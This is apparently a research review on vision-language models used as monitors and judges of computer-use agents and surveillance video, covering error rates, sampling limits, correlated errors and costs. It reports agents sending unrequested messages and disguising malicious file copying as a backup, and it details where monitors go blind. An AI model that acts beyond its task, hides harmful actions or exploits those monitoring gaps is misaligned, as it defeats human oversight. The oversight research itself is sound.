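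The added screenshots competed for influence over the judge's verdict, but this is weak evidence of salience bias because they differed from the noise in meaning as well as appearance, and the researchers did not vary how prominent anything was. Stronger models may also be less affected.

One remedy is to examine screenshots separately. In *SeekJudge*, one component reads a written timeline of the run, picks a screenshot and writes a question about it, and a second component answers from that image alone. With a pair of stronger models, adding this step to the written timeline raised F1 from 72.6 to 74.9 for whole runs and from 38.7 to 45.7 for finding individual mistaken steps. An independent human expert scored 82.2 for whole runs on the same benchmark, which is deliberately weighted towards unclear cases.

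*EVIDENT* (2026) has a VLM write down the visible evidence in every screenshot, including icons, badges and colours, and a judge then reads the notes. This worked substantially better than giving the judge the raw images, especially for long runs. But the judge can't recover anything missing from the notes. If the note-taking model tends to mention large objects, as VLMs do when describing photographs, it may record a pop-up and leave out a sharing icon.

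A judge with software tools can instead choose which screenshots to open. GPT-5.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9% on the harder part of *AgentHorizon* this way, compared with 68.6% when it received the whole run as small images. Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with tools, at 70.4% compared with 77.6%. The two methods differed in more than image size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution. GPT-5.5 opened an average of about 12 images per run, although the median run had 121 steps. It had to find most of the relevant moments from the log, and would have missed a small change in a screenshot it didn't open.

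### Side effects and harmful actions

A judge can verify that the requested work exists but overlook something else the agent did. In one *AgentHorizon* run, the agent sent an unrequested message to a company-wide chat channel. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

Lù and colleagues call this a "bad side effect": the agent achieves the goal but also does something unrequested that creates cost, risk or exposure. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 24.1% of such cases, and no other model identified more than 12.1%. An identification counted only if the judge rejected the run and chose the right label. On the harder runs, GPT-5.5 accepted only about 30 of 301 failures. Even if all 30 had involved side effects, it would still have rejected 72% of the 107 runs with side effects. It usually rejected these runs but labeled them as another kind of mistake, which could send a human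 reviewer looking for the wrong problem.

Some judges check for side effects separately. One method in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) assesses success, side effects, efficiency and repeated actions in turn, but the benchmark scores only the judgment of success. The Universal Verifier makes a separate pass to look for unrequested actions, such as buying a warranty with a product, because a list of success criteria written in advance can't cover every such action. This resembles the open-ended second pass that caught omitted findings in written radiology cases. The main results for the Universal Verifier don't show how many side effects its extra pass catches.

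In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI monitors detect harm by computer-use agents. Nine models worked as agents on 52 malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing passwords, and four models monitored them. For most pairs of agent and monitor, the monitor detected between 65% and 85% of the tasks, with an average of 77%. The same monitors usually detected more than 90% of simple harmful requests, such as writing fake news.

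Without the agent's reasoning, the average fell to about 65%. In one case, an agent copied image files to another folder, which looked like an ordinary backup, but in its reasoning the agent described doing it "stealthily". The monitors that saw the reasoning also saw the malicious instruction, though, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference. When testing monitors without the reasoning, the researchers also left out tasks that an agent had refused at once, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks.

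Summarising each step and then judging the summaries together improved detection by up to 13%, and the newer of two Claude monitors gained more. The experiment measured only recall and included no harmless tasks, so a monitor that raised an alarm every time would have scored 100%. The monitors also read terminal commands instead of screenshots. A summary of commands can keep the exact file name and setting, but the model has to notice these details in a screenshot before it can summarise them.

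Tian and colleagues cite OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that use language models to monitor deployed systems. For OpenAI, they refer to the system card for Operator, its early computer-use agent. Neither these tests nor the benchmarks of success measured a company's deployed monitor. A deployed monitor's accuracy would depend on the model, the input it receives, and how often harm occurs.

### Changes between screenshots and hidden settings

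A judge that reads every screenshot perfectly can still miss an event that occurs between them. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average delay of 6.51 seconds between when an agent observes the screen and when it acts in OSWorld. A confirmation message could appear and vanish in that time. In the paper's own tests with a large agent, the action was out of date in 17.4% of steps because the screen had changed. In 9.6% of steps, the agent took its next screenshot before the screen was ready.

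The NightWatch system adds a small model that monitors a stream of ten frames per second. The model answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the button the agent is about to click is still there. It can then interrupt the agent, cancel a click or signal that the screen has settled. NightWatch reduced out-of-date actions to 8.3% of steps and premature screenshots to 2.6%. In one test, a second server on a dashboard turned red while the agent was still reasoning about the first, and NightWatch made the agent look again.

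NightWatch checks timing, and the study did not test whether it can detect harm. A monitor could use a similar watcher to save brief events for a larger model to examine. But the watcher runs most of its checks only when a frame differs significantly from the previous one, so a change as small as the sharing icon might not trigger a check, while an animated advertisement could trigger many. The filter could therefore favor large changes before any VLM processes the image.

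Other evidence never appears on the screen. The agent may have changed the file's sharing settings with a command, or the settings may be in a menu it did not reopen. *OpenComputer* (2026) avoids this by pairing each program with software that directly inspects its files, preferences, history and other data. According to the paper, many conditions for success are hidden in the program's state. A monitor with access to that state could look up whether the file is public without recognising a padlock. Its operator would need such a check for every program, and someone would still have to decide which settings matter.

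### Which errors could salience explain?

If a monitor misses the exposed file, the first thing to establish is whether it received any evidence of the exposure.

| Where the evidence is | Could salience bias explain the miss? | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| An icon next to a pop-up, in a screenshot the monitor received | Yes, if the icon was legible | Removing the pop-up or enlarging the icon, depending on the cause |
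| An earlier screenshot the monitor did not receive or open | No, if a fixed rule chose the screenshots | Checking every screenshot |
| A message that appeared between screenshots | No | More frequent screenshots |
| A setting that never appeared on the screen | No | Checking the program's data |

Even if the icon was legible, the monitor may have relied on the agent's account instead of the screenshot. Salience could also matter for earlier screenshots if a model chose which ones to keep based on the images themselves.

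None of these evaluations appears to report accuracy by the size or position of the decisive element. Sun, Cheng and colleagues break down the hard runs by platform and type of failure, and Lù and colleagues break theirs down by type of mistake. The closest test of visual prominence is in *OSReward*, where removing the red marker that shows where the agent clicked did not lower the judges' accuracy. However, a marker on the agent's own click is a poor substitute for a distracting pop-up. How much salience bias reduces accuracy in this use of VLMs is therefore unmeasured.

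A practical first step would be to outline the decisive element in each screenshot from the 123 runs that Wan and colleagues selected, then compare the judges' accuracy on large and small elements, or on elements near the center and near the edge. But they used a GPT-5.5 judge to decide which runs could be judged from a single screenshot, so the selection may leave out cases in which the decisive detail was too small for that model to notice.

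## Finding anomalies in surveillance video

Video anomaly detection is the task of flagging events, such as fights, falls or crashes, that depart from what normally happens in a scene. A camera feed has no log of actions or written reasoning, so a VLM monitoring one has to find all its evidence in the images.

Older systems find anomalies without language. An object detector draws boxes around things on a fixed list, such as people and cars, and other software decides whether they matter. Many anomaly detectors learn from normal footage and flag whatever doesn't fit. A VLM needs no special training, because its operator can describe the events of interest in a sentence and change the description at any time. The wording of that description therefore matters much more than wording did in older systems.

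### A model that nearly always answered "normal"

*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on surveillance footage from a university campus (the ShanghaiTech dataset) and higher-resolution footage from a car park (CHAD). The only model it tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a low-cost model from 2025.

They cut the test videos into clips of one, two or three seconds. Both datasets label every frame as normal or anomalous, and a clip counted as anomalous if any of its frames was. The model had to answer with only a 1 for an anomaly or a 0 for normal.

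A person wrote one of the 13 prompts, and versions of ChatGPT and Gemini wrote the other 12. In the results, each of these 12 is named after the chatbot that wrote it. "GPT instant medium", for example, is a medium-length prompt that ChatGPT wrote and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered. It describes an anomaly as any human action that is unexpected, unsafe or out of the ordinary, and instructs the model to treat routine actions as normal. The researchers tried every prompt with and without a list of the dataset's anomaly classes, such as fighting and theft.

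| Dataset and clip length | Prompt | Without classes: precision | Without classes: recall | Without classes: F1 | Classes named: precision | Classes named: recall | Classes named: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, 3 s | GPT instant medium | 100% | 4.5% | 0.09 | 81.2% | 53.3% | 0.64 |
| ShanghaiTech, 3 s | Gemini pro short | 82.4% | 17.8% | 0.29 | 80.8% | 47.9% | 0.60 |
| ShanghaiTech, 3 s | GPT instant long | 100% | 2.9% | 0.06 | 90.3% | 8.9% | 0.16 |
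| CHAD, 2 s | Gemini pro long | 92.9% | 2.1% | 0.04 | 90.2% | 33.6% | 0.48 |
| CHAD, 3 s | Human | 98.5% | 7.8% | 0.14 | 90.2% | 6.7% | 0.12 |

Without the class names, precision was mostly between 90% and 100%, and recall was mostly below 10%. The first row shows why F1 is useful here. A simple average of 100% precision and 4.5% recall would be about 52%, which sounds respectable for a monitor that misses almost everything. F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers:

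without classes: 2 × 1.00 × 0.0446 / (1.00 + 0.0446) ≈ 0.09

classes named: 2 × 0.8116 × 0.5333 / (0.8116 + 0.5333) ≈ 0.64

For every 1,000 anomalous clips, the prompt without classes would catch about 45 and raise no false alarms, while the prompt with classes would catch 533 and raise about 124 false alarms.

In the abstract, the researchers describe this as an improvement in the "peak" F1 from 0.09 to 0.64, but 0.09 is that one prompt's score, and the best score without classes was 0.29. The precision figures are also hard to judge because the researchers don't report the share of anomalous clips in the test, which is the precision a monitor would have if it raised alarms at random.

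### Unclear relevance or reluctance to raise an alarm?

Yao and colleagues conclude that the model mainly lacks "intent" rather than "sight", meaning that it can detect the events but can't identify which ones to report. The effect of the class names supports this, since the footage was the same with and without them. But the best prompt still missed nearly half of the anomalous ShanghaiTech clips, and the list of names barely helped some of the others.

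ShanghaiTech's labels count cycling and skateboarding in a pedestrian area as anomalies, which may have made the task especially unclear. A model told that everyday actions are normal could detect a cyclist and still reasonably answer 0. As with the narrow instructions in the radiology tests, the model would have followed the prompt without giving the operator what they wanted.

A list of classes could also work by making the model more likely to raise an alarm about anything. The drop in precision from 100% to 81% fits either explanation. A test could distinguish them by naming classes that don't occur in the footage. If recall rose just as much, the list would be making the model more likely to raise alarms in general.

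Other evidence also suggests that VLMs under-report anomalies. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a "strong normality bias" in models asked directly about anomalies. The models often fail to recognise crimes and understate what the footage shows.

*A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (Song and Lee, 2026) examines the probabilities that a VLM assigns to possible answers before it gives one. The VLM usually gives the most likely answer. If it puts the probability of "yes" at 5% for one clip and 45% for another, it answers "no" to both, even though it rates the second as much more suspicious.

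The researchers compared the final answers with the probabilities for four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(*s*⁺ > *s*⁻) + ½ P(*s*⁺ = *s*⁻)

Here *s*⁺ is the score of the anomalous frame and *s*⁻ that of the normal one. Guessing gives 50%. On UCF-Crime, a collection of real crime footage, the yes-or-no answers reached 72.2% and the probabilities 85.3%. The probabilities contained information about anomalies that was missing from the answers. Among inputs to which a model had answered "no", they ranked anomalies above normal inputs 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

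An operator with access to the probabilities could therefore raise an alarm at, say, 20% instead of 50%. This would catch more anomalies but also cause more false alarms. When Song and Lee used the test labels to choose the best threshold, yes-or-no scoring improved by 1 to 28 points but still fell short of the full probabilities. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since any single threshold reduces the scores to two values. Ranking clips by probability would still help a guard decide which to review first.

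Commercial models don't always provide these probabilities, and the study did not test any commercial models. Asking the model for a rating is a partial substitute. On UCF-Crime, ratings from 0 to 9 raised the AUROC of the answers to 78.7%. Finer scales added little, because the models used only about 14 of the 91 ratings on the finest scale.

All 1,118 videos in *TAU-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contain an anomaly. Six open models recognised this 89% to 98% of the time, which seems to contradict the results above, but a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The researchers also selected videos in which the anomaly was visible and easy to follow. These lasted 27 seconds on average, which gives a model much more information than a one-second clip.

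### Following the operator's definition

A monitor that readily raises alarms may still raise them about the wrong events. *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* (Song and Lee, 2026) calls this "definition blindness", meaning that the system detects unusual events regardless of which ones the operator asked about.

A detector can score well on ordinary tests without using the definition of an anomaly it is given. LaGoVAD, which is designed to accept written definitions, had an AUROC of 85.9% on a test in which the definition varied. A part of the same system that never received the definition reached 84.7%. Nearly 88% of the frames that the detector had to reject were normal, so it could do well just by telling unusual events from ordinary ones.

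Song and Lee's stricter test uses clips that contain two kinds of anomaly, such as a shooting and an explosion. It leaves out the normal frames and measures how much the right definition helps the system rank the right event higher:

gain = AUROC(matching definition) − AUROC(other definition)

A system that ignores the definition has a gain of zero. The table gives results for general-purpose VLMs on clips that the researchers assembled from separate events, and on 43 natural videos with several kinds of anomaly.

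| Model | Assembled clips, three datasets | Natural videos |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 27 to 36 points | −2.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22 to 36 points | −3.2 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20 to 31 points | −6.1 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6 to 20 points | 0.6 points |

In the natural videos, the definition didn't help these models find the right event. The small negative values could be due to chance, since there were so few videos. The labels may also be less clear-cut, because events in one incident can blend into each other, as when someone fires a gun during a riot. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a detector that Song and Lee trained for this purpose gained 36.1 points on the same videos.

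Neither this test nor the one by Yao and colleagues varies salience. Suppose a camera in a station hall records someone stealing a bag near the edge of the picture while a brightly dressed group dances in the middle. To find out whether the dancers cause the monitor to miss the theft, a researcher would have to remove them and leave the theft unchanged. The researcher would have to test the effects of the theft's size and duration separately, with the dancers still there. Changing the rule from "report thefts" to "report dancing" would show whether the monitor's response follows relevance.

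In one *TAU-Bench* example, a black car hits a fuel pump at a petrol station. Sa2VA-InternVL3-14B described the accident plausibly, but when it had to mark the vehicle involved, it tracked a different one. This looks like distraction, but Yang and colleagues don't say whether the other vehicle was larger or more central, so the error can't be attributed to salience. The example does show that a model can describe an accident plausibly and still direct a guard to the wrong car.

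Six models scored an average of 12 points higher at marking the right object when they were given a correct description of the event than when they used their own descriptions. The best score was still only 56 out of 100, so the models had trouble both working out what to look for and finding it in the picture.

### Missed thefts and invented weapons

Some events are hard to recognise because they look like ordinary contact between people. For *ExtrAnom*, Sangeeta, Dogra and colleagues (2026) collected 501 videos of crimes against women, including stalking, harassment and necklace snatching, and 500 normal videos. Much of the footage comes from security cameras and phones, and some is dark, blurred or filmed from far away.

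The researchers looked most closely at Holmes-VAU, a small VLM trained to describe anomalies. It misclassified about 66% of the videos and misidentified 78% of dangerous objects, such as guns and knives. In a video from an older dataset, two men on a motorcycle slow down beside a woman, and one of them tears off her necklace. Holmes-VAU described a man stopping to talk to her.

Models also described events that did not happen. In one video of a necklace theft, Holmes-VAU misreported the theft as a shooting involving a man with a gun. Video-ChatGPT, an older model, described a man and a woman hitting each other with a stick. InternVL3-8B reported nothing unusual. The first two models would get full credit on a test that only counted alarms, even though their reports would lead a guard to prepare for the wrong emergency.

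Sangeeta and colleagues blame a lack of suitable training data. Holmes-VAU was trained on UCF-Crime, which has only one video of a necklace theft, so the model may have substituted a kind of crime more common in that dataset. Training it on *ExtrAnom* made its descriptions more similar to the human ones, raising one measure from 0.20 to 0.33. Qwen's model had a related weakness. It tended to describe general actions such as walking, pushing and falling, while people named the action that made the event a crime, such as following or snatching.

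Poor visibility could also explain some of these errors. About 15% of the dataset consists of long shots, 13% is low-resolution and 8% is dark, but the study doesn't give error rates for each group. It also doesn't compare crowded scenes with empty ones.

### Small vehicles on a motorway

Distance matters in road camera footage because a crash far down the road may cover only a few pixels. In *Zoom In, Reason Out*, Mao, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested models on 36 motorway recordings, each lasting two to six minutes and including a distant incident such as a car stopping or swerving. The models received the footage in eight-second windows. An incident counted as found only if the model reported it in the right window.

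| Model | Input | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Full frames | 11% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Full frames | 14% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | Full frames | 36% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Full frames | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Selected frames, cropped | 94% |

Kimi K2.6, a much larger model from 2026, found 30 of the 36 incidents without help, so small targets are less of an obstacle for strong models. Qwen3-VL-8B found 4 on its own and 34 when other software chose what to show it. The difference between Kimi's 30 and Qwen's 34 could be due to chance.

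That software, VIBES, tracks every vehicle and predicts how it should be moving. For speed, the prediction combines the vehicle's own earlier average with the current average of the vehicles around it:

expected speed = (*w*₁ × own average + *w*₂ × neighbours' average) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

Each weight is larger when there are more measurements and they vary less. With equal weights, if a car had been travelling at 30 units and its neighbours are now doing 10, its expected speed is 20. Slowing down in a queue is therefore less surprising than on an open road. If a vehicle departs too far from the prediction, VIBES crops the area around it in several frames and sends the crops to the VLM.

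In effect, VIBES measures how much motion contrasts with its surroundings. This is salience in the narrow sense used in research on human attention, but applied to motion instead of colour. The method works on a motorway because a vehicle that moves unlike the others is often the one that matters, but it would work less well in a playground.

Mao and colleagues think models fail on full frames because normal and visually salient content drowns out the distant vehicle. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the crops removed the surroundings, enlarged the vehicle and picked out the right moment all at once. The study also scored whether models named the right type of incident and described its details correctly, but it didn't measure false alarms. Every recording contains a known incident, so a monitor that raised an alarm in every window would have had a recall of 100%.

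### Events between frames

In video, an event can stand out because of its movement, its suddenness or how long it lasts. A VLM that receives one frame per second misses much of this information. Fast movement helps people notice an unexpected object, but a VLM may miss a fast event because it can start and end between frames.

Suppose the software takes one frame every *T* seconds, and an event lasting *d* seconds begins at a random moment. If *d* is shorter than *T*, a frame captures the event only if it begins within the *d* seconds before that frame. Those moments make up *d* out of every *T* seconds:

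P(captured) = *d* / *T* if *d* < *T*, and 1 otherwise

| Event lasts | One frame every 5 s | Every 1 s | Every 0.5 s | Every 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.4 s | 8% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 s | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 s | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At one frame per second, the monitor captures no frame of 60% of events that last 0.4 seconds, so the model never receives them. If the model recognises 80% of the events it does receive, overall recall is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Changing the prompt cannot raise recall above 40%.

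One frame may also not be enough. A hand near a necklace could belong to a thief or a friend, and it may take a second frame to tell which. If frames are *T* seconds apart and an event lasts *d* seconds, where *d* is between *T* and 2*T*, the chance of capturing the event in two frames is (*d* − *T*)/*T*. At one frame per second, a theft lasting 1.4 seconds always appears in at least one frame, but it appears in two only 40% of the time.

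Longer events take up more of a model's input, much as larger objects do. At one frame per second, a van parked in view for a minute appears in 60 frames, while a 0.4-second theft appears in one at most. Models give large objects too much weight, but it seems no one has tested whether they do the same with long events.

Sampling may also have affected the results on ShanghaiTech and CHAD. Yao and colleagues chose Gemini because it takes in video directly, while other models, they say, break it into separate images. According to Google, Gemini also extracts individual frames, by default one per second. The researchers don't say which rate they used. At the default rate, Gemini would receive a one-second clip as roughly a single still image. A clip counted as anomalous if even one of its frames was, so the model could have missed some events because the frames showing them were never sampled.

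Longer clips, which contain more frames, raised F1 on ShanghaiTech by up to 0.17 for most prompts that named the classes. They made little difference on CHAD, so a shortage of frames is unlikely to be the only problem.

A higher frame rate solves the sampling problem but uses more tokens. At Gemini's default of about 70 tokens per video frame, a single camera's footage takes about 6 million visual tokens a day at one frame per second and 30 million at five. Google's agentic mode can reduce this number, but it may skip the footage that contains the anomaly.

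### VLMs behind cheaper detectors

Cost is one reason to use a VLM only after something has happened. *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (2026) describes a design in which lightweight detectors analyse the video in real time and call a VLM to explain each anomaly they find. Because the VLM does not control the alarm, biases it learned from internet data should not affect whether the alarm is raised. VIBES works in a similar order, but its VLM can still find no clear anomaly. VIBES processed the motorway recordings at about three times playback speed and took just over three seconds to explain an incident.

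The detector limits what this kind of system can find. If it catches 90% of relevant events and the VLM confirms 90% of those, overall recall is 81%. A detector that responds to movement may never trigger the VLM for a fire exit blocked by a stack of boxes, and rewriting the VLM's instructions won't change that.

Another way to specify what is normal is to give the system a reference image. The *PLaMo 2.1-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a VLM that inspects power plants by comparing a drone's current photograph with an earlier one of the same place. It first marks and labels possible anomalies in the full image, then labels each one again from a crop, because background clutter can make the first label unreliable.

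The PLaMo developers also found that naming classes can prevent false alarms. A version of the model trained to look for any new "object" flagged irrelevant items, such as a tablet in a worker's hand, more often than a version trained with specific class names. The second version's training lists deliberately included things that weren't in the picture, so the model learned not to report something just because it was in the prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, class names had mostly reduced misses but increased false alarms. Their effect seems to depend on whether the model usually reports too little or too much.

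All of these results come from recorded footage or photographs, and published error rates for VLMs on live cameras appear to be scarce. To learn how a monitor will perform, an operator would have to test it on ordinary hours from the same cameras as well as on known incidents. Footage collected only from incident reports can't be used to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms, and it leaves out whatever nobody reported.

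## What missed details cost a monitor

If a monitor rarely misses large things but often misses small ones, its recall depends on what share of the violations are small. The worked example below shows how much this matters. Its token counts and prices are real, and all its other numbers are invented.

Of 10,000 sessions in which an agent uses a computer, 100 contain a violation. The evidence is large in 60 of these, such as a payment form that fills the window, and small in the other 40, such as a sharing icon. The monitor misses 5% of the violations with large evidence and 40% of those with small evidence.

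misses = 60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.40 = 3 + 16 = 19

Its recall is therefore 81%. Small violations make up 40% of the total but 84% of the misses.

If 90% of the violations in a test set were large, the same monitor's recall would be 91.5%. A test set could easily be skewed this way, since conspicuous violations are easier to collect. The mix can also change after testing, because if the operator fixes the problems that the monitor reports, the remaining ones will tend to be those it is more likely to miss. With 20 large violations and 80 small ones, the same monitor misses 33, so its recall falls to 67%. An operator who knows the two miss rates separately can recalculate recall for any mix, but cannot do so from an overall score alone.

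The monitor also raises false alarms in 2% of the 9,900 harmless sessions, or 198. With the 81 violations it catches, that makes 279 alarms, and only 29% of them are real.

That 2% applies to a whole session. If a session has 20 screenshots and the monitor has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm on each, it will raise at least one false alarm in 33% of harmless sessions. To stay at 2% per session, its rate per screenshot must be no more than about 0.1%.

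### Putting a price on errors

A simple model of the cost has three parts:

expected cost = misses × cost per miss + false alarms × review cost + computing cost

Suppose a miss costs $1,000 on average and dismissing a false alarm takes $5 worth of a person's time. The monitor is Claude Opus 5.5, and it examines 20 screenshots per session, one at a time. Under Anthropic's rules, a 1920 by 1080 screenshot takes 69 × 39 patches, or 2,691 visual tokens. Each request also includes 500 tokens of instructions and produces a 100-token answer. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, the model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

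cost per screenshot = (3,191 × $4 + 100 × $20) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.0148

For 200,000 screenshots, that comes to $2,953. Token counts from different companies are not comparable. OpenAI uses larger patches and multiplies the patch count by 1.2, which gives 2,448 tokens for the same screenshot at full size. At the $10 per million tokens listed on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the image alone costs 2.4 cents, compared with 1.1 cents on Opus 5.5.

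| Situation | Misses | False alarms | Cost of misses | Review | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 19 | 198 | $19,000 | $990 | $2,953 | $22,943 |
| 20 large, 80 small | 33 | 198 | $33,000 | $990 | $2,953 | $36,943 |
| Original mix, lower alarm threshold | 13 | 594 | $13,000 | $2,970 | $2,953 | $18,923 |

Misses account for most of the total cost at these prices. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much per token and would cut the computing cost to $74, but three more misses would cancel the saving. Haiku did far worse than Anthropic's strongest public model on the visual questions set by Kelly and colleagues, so the operator should measure its miss rates before switching.

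The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every real violation in an alarm, and it ignores the time they spend on these violations. It also uses one average cost for all misses. An icon's size doesn't indicate how much harm it reveals, so if violations that look small on screen are more serious than those that look large, each kind needs its own cost.

### When to lower the alarm threshold

Lowering the threshold for an alarm pays if

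extra violations caught × cost per miss > extra false alarms × review cost

In the last row of the table, a lower threshold reduces the miss rate for small violations from 40% to 25% and raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 6%. The monitor catches six more violations, worth $6,000, and raises 396 more false alarms, which cost $1,980 to review. The change saves about $4,000, even though the share of alarms that are real falls from 29% to 13%. An operator who required that share to be at least, say, 25% would have rejected the change.

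The lower threshold produces 66 false alarms for each extra violation it catches, so it is worth using only if a review costs less than about $15. With 80 small violations instead of 40, it catches 12 more than the higher threshold, with 33 false alarms for each, so it is worth using up to about $30 per review. The right threshold therefore depends on the mix of violations as well as on the prices.

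If the monitor gives a trustworthy probability *p* that a session contains a violation, the rule becomes simpler. It should raise an alarm when

*p* > review cost / (review cost + cost per miss)

Here the cut-off is 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. When the original monitor raises no alert, the chance of a violation is 19 in 9,721, or 0.2%, so paying people to check all those sessions would not be worthwhile unless a miss cost more than about $2,550.

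When a model misses a detail and is certain of its wrong answer, an operator would have to lower the threshold almost to zero to catch the miss. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes examples in which three separately trained VLMs ignored the part of the image that mattered and gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

### What a second monitor adds

Adding another monitor, and reviewing a session if either raises an alarm, looks like an easy improvement. If each misses 40% of small violations and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If they miss exactly the same ones, the miss rate stays at 40% and the second monitor adds nothing but its cost. Between these extremes, for two monitors with the same miss rate *m* and a correlation *r* between their misses,

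P(both miss) = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) provides the main measurement of this correlation in VLMs. It compared the errors of 17 open models from eight families on three sets of questions about images. The correlation averaged 0.46 to 0.58 between models from different families, depending on the set, and 0.59 to 0.73 within a family. The table applies those figures to the example.

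| Second monitor | Correlation of errors | Small violations missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 16% |
| From another family | 0.46 to 0.58 | 27% to 30% |
| From the same family | 0.59 to 0.73 | 30% to 34% |
| Misses the same items | 1 | 40% |

A second monitor from another model family would thus give roughly half the improvement expected if the two monitors' errors were independent. The true figure could be somewhat better. Bugaud's questions range from trivial to impossible, which makes models' errors correlate, and part of that correlation disappears when all the violations are small. Faulty or oddly worded reference answers also raise the measured correlation, because they count against every model at once.

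Sumyk and Kosovan tested models as judges of computer-use agents, which allows a rough check in a setting closer to monitoring. On Windows tasks, GPT-4o gave the wrong verdict on 29% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 25%. There were only two possible verdicts, so exactly one model was wrong whenever they disagreed. Their kappa of 0.66 implies that they disagreed on at most about 17% of runs, if chance agreement was at least 50%.

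P(both wrong) ≥ (0.29 + 0.25 − 0.17) / 2 ≈ 0.18

If the two judges' errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 7% of runs. By the same calculation, both were wrong on about 15% of Linux runs, compared with 5% if their errors were independent, and on 4% of Mac runs, compared with 1%. Some of these shared errors must come from mistakes in the benchmarks' rules or from final screenshots that don't show what happened, and choosing a different second judge wouldn't prevent those.

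*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) compared small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 17,056 questions about everyday photographs. It counted a question as wrong for a model only if the model failed it three times. For each pair of models, both failed on 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one of them failed on. If each model failed on 15% of the questions and their errors were independent, this overlap would be about 8%. When two models failed on the same question, a GPT-5 classifier assigned both failures to the same one of 12 error types 71% to 76% of the time. Some of that agreement is expected, since questions about counting mostly lead to errors in counting.

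Every model in a panel can miss the same detail. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine commercially deployed VLMs on 452 images, each with an essential part of an object removed. Individual models missed the absence in 30% to 60% of the images, and all nine missed it in 73. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have missed it in only about five images, even if every model had been as poor as the worst.

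Researchers who study panels of judges express this as an effective number of independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation of their errors. Nine language models judging short texts had a correlation of 0.39 and were worth about 2.2 independent judges. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5. Bugaud puts the 17 VLMs at 2.5 to 3.6 using a different method, and Kohli's formula would put them at no more than two. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from one developer, so buying two of the best models doesn't guarantee much diversity.

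These numbers describe panels of models that vote, which is a poor way to combine monitors. In 1.5% to 6.5% of Bugaud's questions, the best model was right and a weighted vote overruled it. A monitor that correctly reports the sharing icon could be outvoted in the same way. Reviewing every session that any monitor flags avoids this, but each monitor adds its own false alarms. Two monitors with independent false alarms at 2% each would produce 392 false alarms, compared with 198 for one monitor.

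Running the same model twice gives even less protection. In the path-tracing test from *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), agreement (kappa) between repeated runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, and two runs that failed on the same image often gave the same wrong sequence of eight colours. Hou and colleagues found that asking again corrected only 6% to 16% of errors.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) tested repeated runs of a language model that checks written records of agents' work. Some faults were claims that nothing in the record supported, such as that the agent had cancelled a subscription. A majority vote of three runs missed 42 of 50 such faults, and in 32 of these, none of the three runs raised an alarm. The vote took 30.2 seconds per record, compared with 10.4 for a single run, and brought no measurable gain. Flagging a record when any of the three runs raised an alarm increased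 recall on these faults from 16% to 36%, but would lower overall precision from 82% to 70% if 5% of records were faulty.

Two monitors that receive the same screenshot and instruction can miss the same details because of their shared input as well as their shared training. If the software has shrunk an icon to six pixels, no model can recover the lost detail. Changing the second monitor's input may therefore help more than changing its model, and the usual remedies for small details do change the input.

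### The price of three remedies

An operator can enlarge part of the screenshot, ask a second, open-ended question about it, or add a text description of the interface. Earlier experiments found gains from all three, but few of those experiments involved monitors. The next table gives the cost of each remedy for the same 200,000 screenshots on Opus 5.5. The last column shows how many more violations each remedy must catch to cover its computing cost, excluding the cost of any extra false alarms.

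| Remedy | Extra tokens per screenshot | Extra computing cost | Extra delay | Catches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crop, 1000 × 1000 pixels, of a known area | 1,296 | $1,037 | Small, in the same request | 2 |
| All four quarters of the screen at double size | 10,764 | $8,611 | Larger, in the same request | 9 |
| Open-ended second pass with a 200-token answer | 3,391 | $3,353 | A second call, which can run in parallel | 4 |
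| Interface text, 10 kB | 2,500 | $2,000 | Time to extract and read the text | 2 |
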